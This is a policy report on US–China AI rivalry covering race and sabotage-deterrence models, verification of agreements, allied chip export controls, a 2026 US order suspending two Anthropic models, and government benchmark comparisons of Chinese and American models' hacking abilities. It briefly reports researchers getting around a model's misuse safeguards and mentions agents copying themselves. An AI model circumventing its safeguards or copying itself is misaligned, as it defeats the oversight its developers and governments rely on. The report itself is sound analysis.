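The percentages are useful for their pattern, not as forecasts. Less enmity makes the race safer in every case, without any enforcement. To reduce enmity, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. An exchange of test results between Washington and Beijing could therefore do harm if it revealed how close the race was. At lower enmity, however, the race can be safer when teams know everyone's capability than when each knows only its own.

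When every team knows every team's capabilities, the leader's level of safety equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, e, up to a maximum of 1. A larger lead therefore makes the leader more careful. This is a formal version of the argument for keeping the best chips among the allies, but greater enmity can cancel the benefit. If the lead doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 while enmity doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's level of safety stays at 0.5.

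In the model, the race ends once, with a single winner. Real developers release new AI systems every few months and can learn from one another's accidents, so they have more chances to correct a dangerous choice.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A rival may also hold back because it fears an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. If one state seemed close to an overwhelming advantage through AI, another could sabotage the project, for example with a cyberattack. Knowing this, neither would try for such an advantage. The paper says it is describing a situation that may soon exist, not recommending attacks, and that states could keep the situation stable with careful management.

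*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper about the race to build AI with broadly human-level abilities, treats deterrence as promising because it slows both sides instead of speeding them up as a race does. But it argues that threats of sabotage could escalate into armed conflict, and that deterrence would more plausibly delay advanced AI than stop it permanently. It adds that if developers protected their projects well against hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would rest only on the threat of missile strikes and would be dangerously unstable.

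Better security therefore has a drawback under this theory. Allied guidance urges companies to protect their models from theft, but many of the same defences would also keep saboteurs out. It is also unclear what should provoke an attack, because a training run for a decisive military system might look from outside like one for a commercial chatbot.

Deterrence doesn't require an agreement, but an agreement could make it safer by specifying which projects each side considers threatening and giving each side a way to check that the other isn't pursuing one.

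### Checking on a rival

Both retaliation and deterrence depend on knowing what the rival is doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites the Cuban Missile Crisis as evidence that a near-disaster can make even enemies cooperate quickly, but cautions that states might still refuse unless they could verify each other's compliance. This is a good reason to develop verification methods before a crisis.

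*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers how the United States and China could check a bilateral deal if either might spend billions of dollars to evade it. Inspectors could visit data centres to count the chips, and rerun a declared computation to confirm that it happened as stated. These methods work best together, because a chip count doesn't show what the chips are computing, and rerunning a declared training run can't reveal a secret one on undeclared chips.

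Inspections also have to be frequent. If a forbidden training run takes three months and inspectors come once a year, a government could finish the run, move the model elsewhere and return the chips to ordinary work before anyone arrived. If each round lasts three months, discovery could take four rounds, and d would then have to be at least 0.84 with the original payoffs.

Bucknall and colleagues warn that inspection could help a rival by revealing a data centre's hardware and its weak points. If rivals developed a checking tool together, one of them might also hide a flaw in it and later use the flaw to fake compliance. Publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws would reduce this risk. To limit what each country could learn from flights over another's territory, the Open Skies Treaty required certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

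In 2025, Bucknall and colleagues called methods for securely verifying computing hardware "nascent" and said they would probably have to resist physical tampering. A deal made soon would have to rely heavily on human inspectors and each country's own intelligence gathering.

### Safety research that rivals can share

Rivals that don't trust each other enough for inspections might still do safety research together, but this can strengthen a competitor. For example, training models on people's judgements of the models' answers makes them safer but also more useful. Bucknall and colleagues identify four dangers. Joint work could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than its partner, expose national secrets, or give a hostile partner the chance to do damage, for instance by planting a hidden flaw.

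One paper concludes that research on verification and shared protocols is easier for rivals to share than computing infrastructure and evaluations. Protocols mostly contain what everyone already knows, though states and companies do try to shape standards in their own favour. Shared computers are riskier because a partner could use them to build something harmful.

The risk of sharing evaluations depends on what they test. A test for false or biased answers reveals little, but a test of hacking ability may involve sensitive information. Testers also use special techniques to get the best performance out of a model, and a rival could use those techniques to improve its own models. Telling a model to "think step by step" was once such a technique, and some developers have since built it into their products.

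A shared definition of an AI incident, with rules on what to report and to whom, looks like one of the safest subjects for the US–China talks because neither country would have to give the other access to a model. The planned exchange of testing practices is riskier.

Rivals don't always need an agreement to share safety technology. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets, and Americans were safer if Soviet weapons were less likely to go off by accident. An AI developer that found a simple way to stop agents from copying themselves might have a similar reason to tell its Chinese competitors.

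### What to expect from the AI statements

The theories lead to different expectations depending on whether the rival is a party to the statement.

| Theory | Rival excluded | Rival included |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | The rival has no promise to break, and allies must keep theirs | Restraint if cheating comes to light quickly and both sides value the future |
| Selection | Allies may promise more, but the rival promises nothing | Good compliance with little change in conduct |
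| Race | More caution from a wider lead, less from greater enmity | More caution on both sides if enmity falls |
| Deterrence | Little effect, unless better security makes sabotage harder | Clearer limits and fewer attacks by mistake |

When a statement excludes the rival, the compliance model applies to the allies. Suppose several countries agree to withhold chipmaking equipment from China. The payoff for cheating alone is the whole market, because the other countries refuse to sell. The supply-chain coalition could therefore restrain China only if its members caught and punished one another's sales, or if each had its own reasons not to sell. Downs and colleagues suggest that small groups of committed states may manage deeper cooperation than large ones, but say they do not know whether states have to choose between deep cooperation and wide membership.

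When China joins a statement, the selection argument implies that it will sign up to what it already intends to do and then keep its word. A Chinese programme that Beijing cancelled, delayed or opened to inspection because of a promise would be evidence against this. Under the retaliation model, a promise can change what China does, but only if the United States can see whether the change has happened. A channel for reporting accidents should be easier to sustain than a limit on training, since each side usually gains from a warning and has less to gain by withholding one than by breaking a limit.

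The race model can support opposite predictions about denying chips to China, because doing so could both widen the American lead and increase hostility. If the wider lead had the larger effect, American developers would test more and release powerful models more slowly as the controls tightened. Developers in both countries would instead cut corners to catch up or stay ahead if the hostility had the larger effect.

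## Trade and enforcement records of the chip controls shared with allies

Controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools are the only form of allied cooperation meant to deny China something it needs. The US rules of December 2024 explicitly aimed to delay China's development of advanced AI, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024). There is more evidence about these controls than about any declaration, because companies report their sales and some smugglers are prosecuted. But much of that evidence concerns rules that the United States made alone. The allied controls are mainly limits that Japan and the Netherlands placed on their own toolmakers in 2023.

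### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, classifies AI chips mainly by speed. It calculates a chip's total processing performance (TPP) by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip can do each second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

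Under the first rules, of October 7, 2022, a chip bound for China needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia then designed the H800, which did arithmetic as fast as the H100 but had slower links, and sold it legally in China. A year later BIS replaced the link-speed test with one of performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. Density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip now needed a licence if its TPP reached 4,800, or if its TPP reached 1,600 and its density reached 5.92. Designers could therefore no longer avoid the rule by splitting a fast chip into smaller ones. Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, had a TPP of about 2,400 and a low density, so it was legal under the new rules.

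BIS separately restricts the sale of equipment and software to Chinese plants that make "advanced-node" chips. Processors fall into this category if they are made with a 16/14-nanometre or smaller process or have transistors that are not flat, according to Holland & Knight (2024). Memory chips have their own thresholds. In December 2024 BIS also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips need.

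The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, so these rules would achieve little if they covered only goods leaving the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends American jurisdiction to goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip is made this way. If a Chinese company designed a fast AI chip and ordered it from TSMC, TSMC would need an American licence to deliver it. The December 2024 rules extended this jurisdiction to more foreign-made goods, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

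The effect of a licence requirement depends on how BIS reviews applications. BIS will almost certainly reject an application under a "presumption of denial". Under case-by-case review, it may approve the application and can attach conditions.

### The understanding with Japan and the Netherlands

In October 2022, the United States imposed chip controls on China without its allies. American toolmakers lost Chinese customers, who could still buy from Japanese and Dutch suppliers. On January 27, 2023, officials from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in Washington. They did not publish a text, so outsiders can examine the national rules that followed but can't compare what each government did with what it promised.

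Japan announced in March 2023 that it would require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, including machines for cleaning, etching and coating silicon wafers. The rule took effect on July 23. It made exports to 42 friendly countries and territories easier than exports elsewhere, but did not name China. The Dutch rule, which took effect on September 1, covered some coating equipment and the more advanced of ASML's immersion lithography machines, which print circuits through a thin layer of water. ASML's best machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, had never gone to China, because the Dutch government had withheld a licence since 2019.

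Japan and the Netherlands both presented these rules as their own national security decisions. But within eight months of the Washington talks, both had restricted goods that their companies had been free to sell, which is good evidence that the understanding changed their policy. The Japanese and Dutch rules also influenced American policy. Mondaq describes the US tool controls of October 2023 as an apparent attempt to match them.

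China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023, the year of the Dutch rule. Chinese factories bought older machines, which were still legal, and hurried to take delivery of newer ones while they could. Despite this rise, the controls may have limited what those factories could buy later, though stockpiling delayed the effect. In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its licensing requirement to two older ASML models that the United States was already restricting under its own rules.

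### Quotas, bans and permits

American policy on the chips themselves has been much less steady. In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule (*Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*). It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and for the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models. Eighteen close partners, including Japan and the Netherlands, would have been largely exempt, while most other countries would have had quotas. The Semiconductor Industry Association objected that the rule covered "a vast array of mainstream computing products" (SIA, 2025). Companies had until May 15 to comply (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025), but days before that date the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It did not issue a replacement for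 eighteen months.

In April 2025 the US government began requiring licences to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and Nvidia disclosed a $5.5 billion charge, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). By August the US government had reversed course and was granting licences in return for a share of the revenue, while Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip.

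In December 2025 Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a chip roughly six times as powerful as the H20, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs* (2026). BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on January 15, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The conditions included a cap on shipments to China at half the number sold for use in the United States, and buyer checks to prevent unauthorised remote use. An independent US laboratory also had to test every shipment, and the chips faced a 25% tariff on entering the United States, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

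BIS also suspended its Affiliates Rule for a year from November 10, 2025, in exchange for China suspending its new controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). BIS had introduced the rule six weeks earlier, in September, to extend its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms they owned at least half of, and Washington had treated it as necessary for national security.

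### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent time on chips located abroad and have the results sent to them. As the controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, partly to supply computing power to China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

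BIS announced a rule against this practice in a statement dated November 15, 2026, and filed the text for public inspection the next day. The rule was published and took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Trump met Xi in Shenzhen the same day.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in certain countries. These include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS will review applications case by case. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Commercial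 recommendation systems, such as those that choose what shoppers or social media users see, are exempt.

A significant volume means more than 12 million TPP, at one data centre or across several linked ones. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that this equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s for the main training of its V3 model in 2024, which would take about five months on 750 such chips. A developer willing to wait that long could therefore train a model of that size within the limit, but could not carry out the much larger training runs and the many experiments that a leading developer needs in 2026.

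The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is a US-headquartered company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates faces a similar requirement, with an exception for approved entities, and that chip designers based in Israel can't qualify for one of the easier routes to having advanced chips made. Singapore, the Emirates and Israel had all signed the Pax Silica group's San Francisco Declaration on November 15, but membership did not exempt them from new American controls that week.

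BIS maintains that providing such computing power to Chinese companies was already illegal under its 2023 rules, which covered chips exported "for an entity" based in China. Companies had built data centres for this purpose, presumably believing it was legal. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had earlier advised that the service of providing computing power fell outside its rules. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its legal authority. A court might therefore have to decide how much of the new rule stands.

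Enforcement depends heavily on foreign data centres. An exporter must keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers, and treat a refusal to provide enough information as a warning sign, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A Chinese developer could still use a shell company in another country to hide its ownership. Malaysia may make that harder, since its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

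### Cutting off foreign users of a model

In June 2026 the US government briefly applied export controls to AI models instead of chips. On June 9 Anthropic had released Fable 5, a general-purpose model with safeguards against misuse in hacking. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, was available only to selected users. On June 12 the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not easily check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

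Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. This worried the government, but Anthropic considered the problem narrow. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Two weeks later, the government let some "trusted" US firms use Mythos again, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

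Allies regained access more slowly than American firms. Australian security agencies had gained access to a preview of Mythos only two weeks before the order. They lost it and still did not have it back in early July, according to Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic's Fable AI*. The Standard's *Mythos and the fight over America's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that the European Commission's access was also unresolved. These agencies wanted to use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems, so the order may have left allied networks less secure for a few weeks.

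The order probably denied China very little. Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from its services since September 2025, so the order added only an obstacle for users who lied about who they were, and for three weeks at most. But it gave allies a reason to depend less on American models. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) predicted that the EU would see the episode as support for its plans for European "AI sovereignty". The article also compares the order to American limits on encryption software in the 1990s, which failed once good encryption was freely available elsewhere. Open-weight models could weaken limits on AI in the same way.

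In November, BIS formally removed the Diffusion Rule's control on the parameters of closed models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose a licence requirement on Anthropic's models, so an ally's access still depends on US decisions that it may not learn about until the evening they are made.

### What the H200 sales can show

H200 sales should be the easiest part of the trade to measure, because they are legal and Nvidia publishes its revenue. In January 2026, Chinese authorities allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 of the chips. In March, Nvidia said it had orders from many Chinese customers. By mid-May, the United States had cleared about ten companies to buy up to 75,000 each. None of the companies had received any chips, and one source said the buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, according to Khaleej Times' *US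 clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026).

In July US officials called the exports "minimal". *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) also reported more licences but hardly any deliveries. That description was fair until August, when ByteDance and Tencent received their first chips, though most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that many of the chips were to go to Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them.

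Nvidia announced on November 17 that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products to China in the quarter ending October 25, and that it had stopped shipping them. It did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent. Three days later Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the H200.

The two statements are compatible. At an assumed $25,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy about 96,000 chips, or 13% of the 750,000 that ten buyers could order under the licences reported in May. So Chinese companies bought few chips compared with what the US government allowed. But 96,000 is not a trivial number, since it is about 128 times the number that a data centre can rent to Chinese companies under the November rule.

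The true number in use in mainland China is probably lower, because the $2.4 billion includes other products of the same generation and US export rules count Hong Kong as part of China. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, and that several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. At the same assumed price, those 600,000 chips would be worth $15 billion, over six times the quarter's sales. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sold or the estimate is too high.

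Chinese companies placed orders in March, so Beijing's import limits explain the low sales better than the lack of demand that Bessent's word "orders" also suggests. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* gives two reported reasons for Beijing's reluctance: it wanted companies to use domestic chips, and it feared that the H200s had hidden vulnerabilities because they had to pass through the United States first. The low sales reflect Beijing's limits more than Washington's, and the sales figures don't cover chips that Chinese companies smuggled, rented abroad or made at home.

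Rented chips may be the largest of these sources. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion next year, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). At the latest quarterly rate, licensed sales would total only $9.6 billion a year. The forecast is one bank's guess, and Nvidia replied that other customers would buy the chips, but Chinese companies would still lose the use of them.

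### Smuggling, Chinese output and shortage

Court cases are the firmest but least complete evidence of smuggling. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, some falsely labeled, between October 2024 and May 2025. At $25,000 each, that is about 6,400 chips. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million, which had gone on to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips.

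Estimates of the total are far higher. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number of AI chips smuggled to China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of 140,000. It relied largely on press reports, sellers' claims and interviews, and modelled its uncertainty about them. Across that range, smuggling could have been anything from a minor problem for the policy to a source of much of what a large Chinese developer would need.

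A newer method is to look for traces of the training hardware in the models themselves. A study described in The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models that suggest their developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are banned from export to China. The method is promising because anyone can repeat it on the published parameters. But it presumably can't distinguish a developer that rented Blackwells in Malaysia from one that smuggled them into Shanghai.

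Chinese chip output is also disputed. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, which implies about 300,000 in 2025. Even the higher figure was small compared with Nvidia's production of faster chips. Both estimates are more than a year old, and neither establishes how many chips Huawei made in 2026.

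Some of this output also relied on a foreign manufacturer. In 2024 investigators found that TSMC had unknowingly made processors for Huawei through another customer, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies later reported that there were more than two million of them. Huawei puts two in each of its leading chips, so it could have made up to a million chips from them, before allowing for defects. BIS responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which requires foundries and chip packagers to check more carefully whom they are working for. The November 2026 rule tightened those checks.

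Chinese developers have said that they are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China". These statements are fairly good evidence that the shortage was real. Executives do have reasons to exaggerate, because a shortage excuses slow progress and complaints might help to loosen the rules. But investors don't like to hear that a company lacks a basic input, and Lin was speaking to other Chinese researchers, whom he had little reason to mislead.

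### A tighter limit or a faster substitute

On one reading, the controls have limited Chinese computing power. Chinese companies paid smugglers, rented chips abroad and complained, which they would have had no reason to do if good domestic chips were plentiful. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in building its own supply, though he has an interest in saying so.

The other view is that the controls have given China's chipmakers a protected market. Nvidia had about 95% of China's advanced chip market before the controls tightened, Khaleej Times reports. By August 2026, James judged that the H200 had arrived too late because domestic chips already dominated the market. Beijing's refusal of H200s is the best evidence for this view, since a government desperate for computing power would be unlikely to leave 600,000 good chips in a warehouse. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company,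 also said it had trained a new model on domestic chips, according to a June report in The Standard.

But China was trying to make its own chips long before the controls. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and has had targets for self-sufficiency since 2015. The controls probably made companies more willing to buy domestic chips they would once have rejected, but China would have paid for new factories anyway. Both readings can also be right at different times, if a shortage this year leads to a stronger Chinese industry in five years. The data below would help to distinguish between them.

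| Data | If the controls still limit China | If substitution has overtaken them |
|---|---|---|
| Price of an hour on a comparable chip in China and elsewhere | Much higher in China | About the same |
| Chinese AI chips made without TSMC processors or stockpiled foreign memory | Few, with slow growth | Many, with fast growth |
| Foreign share of tools in new advanced Chinese factories | Still high | Falling quickly |
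| H200 purchases if Beijing stopped discouraging them | Large | Small |
| Chinese developers' computing power after February 17, 2027 | Falls or stalls | Keeps growing |

Data for the last row of the table will be available first. If the November rule holds and data centres in South-East Asia drop their Chinese customers, developers that rented chips there will have to find other chips. It should become clear during 2027 whether they delay new models or move the work to Huawei chips, although a delay could have other causes. The gap between Chinese and American models is a poor measure of the controls' effect, because Chinese developers can narrow it with better methods or by copying American models.

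### What the allies added

The chip controls relied mostly on American law alone. American companies design the most sought-after chips, and the foreign direct product rule covers the factories that make them. The H20 and H200 decisions were unilateral. So were the November rule and the Mythos order, which both burdened partners.

Allied agreement mattered more for chipmaking tools. The United States could claim jurisdiction over many Japanese and Dutch machines because they contain American technology, and it has used that power to press its partners. But the exporter's own government can also control machines with no American parts, and it can inspect and prosecute the exporter. Washington evidently values these local controls. When BIS extended its reach over foreign-made tools in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls, but not South Korea, Taiwan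 or Singapore.

The controls require ASML and Tokyo Electron to give up sales in China, one of their largest markets. Since January 2026, the US has licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, so a Dutch minister could reasonably ask why ASML should not sell chipmaking machines there. Neither the Netherlands nor Japan appears to have relaxed its rules in response, which suggests that they have their own reasons for keeping them or fear American retaliation.

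If Chinese factories are still struggling to make enough AI chips, the tool controls are a likely cause, and the allies deserve part of the credit, though it is hard to say how much. Chinese chipmakers would probably gain most from ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, but the Netherlands, under American pressure, had already withheld those for more than three years when the American, Dutch and Japanese governments met in January 2023. Their understanding added controls on the better immersion machines and on Japanese equipment, after Chinese factories had already bought a good deal of both.

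## Tests comparing Chinese and American AI models

If the chip controls have slowed China, Chinese AI models should be further behind American ones than they would otherwise have been. Recent estimates of the gap by independent researchers and government testers mostly fall between four and eight months. It is much harder to estimate how much of that gap, if any, the controls caused.

### How to measure a lag in months

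To calculate a lag, researchers find when the leader first passed the score of the follower's best model. The research organisation Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one number.

For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026. It scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, above OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which came out on November 18, 2025. Kimi K2.6 was therefore about five months behind on the day of its release. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, so measuring it only on release days would understate it. Epoch AI instead averages the lag over every day in the period.

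Using this method, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to late 2025. The gap peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed the original GPT-4. By the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April.

Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the trained parameters private. Open-weight models lagged by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, and by four months from January to May 2026. This lag is not a direct measure of the gap between China and the United States. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, but so are some American models, such as Meta's Llama series, and some Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, are closed.

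The two comparisons also define catching up differently. In the US–China comparison, scores within one point count as equal. In the open-weight comparison, Epoch AI resamples the benchmark results many times, recalculates the scores, and counts an open model as level with a closed one if it wins in at least 5% of the samples. The lag rises from four months to six under a stricter rule that requires the open model to have the higher score. The average gap in early 2026 was 8 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

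Even an estimate of six months may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, which their developers can't practise on. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap was almost twice as large as public benchmarks indicated. It cautions that people who run private benchmarks often use outside companies to host the open models, and poor hosting may lower the scores.

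A gap stated in percentage points can make two models look much closer than they are. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap between the two countries' top models at around 3%, the smallest on record. But on Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 from March 2023 scores only about 20% lower than GPT-5.5 from April 2026, though hardly anyone would consider those two models close.

### British tests of hacking ability

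In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, with closed models. The institute gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks, from novice to expert level. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

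The institute also used a longer test called "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI concluded from these results that the best open-weight models trailed by 4 to 7 months. Those released between January and September 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months. V4-Pro was further behind on the long test, doing worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best at hacking.

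The institute warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results. The results also don't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber ability at 6 to 7 months, based on the newer GLM-5.3. Epoch AI used different tests, so this is not good evidence that the gap has grown.

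### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI has tested Chinese models since 2025, beginning with three from DeepSeek. It reported that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it was released in November 2025, but CAISI found it only modestly better than V3.1. Both models solved 40% of one set of hacking challenges, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%.

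To calculate a lag across many benchmarks, CAISI uses a method from the design of school exams. The method assigns each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results and rescales them so that 400 extra points of ability multiply the odds of success by ten.

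On this scale, CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. A 460-point difference multiplies the odds of success by about 14, so on a task that V4 Pro solved half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI judged V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which was eight months older, while in DeepSeek's own results it matched American models only two months older. The two assessments could differ without any cheating, because DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report and CAISI used others, some of them private.

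The choice of benchmark matters a great deal, as the scores in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) illustrate.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 91% | 90% | 96% | 93% |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 75% | 74% | 81% | 90% |
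| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, private) | 42% | 44% | 78% | 80% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive) | 39% | 32% (estimate) | 71% | 66% |

Every model is close to full marks in mathematics, so those tests show almost no difference between them. The large gaps are in longer, multi-step tasks, including the one benchmark here that no developer could have seen. Overall, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In hacking, GLM-5.2 was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and UK AISI's short tasks gave the same result.

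The two institutes then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%. GLM-5.2 scored 24%, compared with 21% in CAISI's report two weeks earlier, which gives some idea of how much such scores can vary. The leading American models averaged about 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

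Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws. But Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack a small, weakly defended network on its own once given initial access. They cautioned that its overall hacking score came from a single benchmark.

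### Whether CAISI can judge a rival's products fairly

A Chinese developer could fairly object that CAISI is not a neutral evaluator, because its parent, the Commerce Department, promotes American AI and restricts China's access to chips. CAISI published its first DeepSeek results with a statement from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's duties under Trump's AI Action Plan also include looking for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in rivals' systems.

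A more technical objection to the safeguard tests is that CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters Z.ai may use on its service, but tested the American models with their developers' filters on. CAISI acknowledges that tests through Z.ai's service might give different results. Its choice is still defensible because anyone can download GLM-5.2 and run it without those filters.

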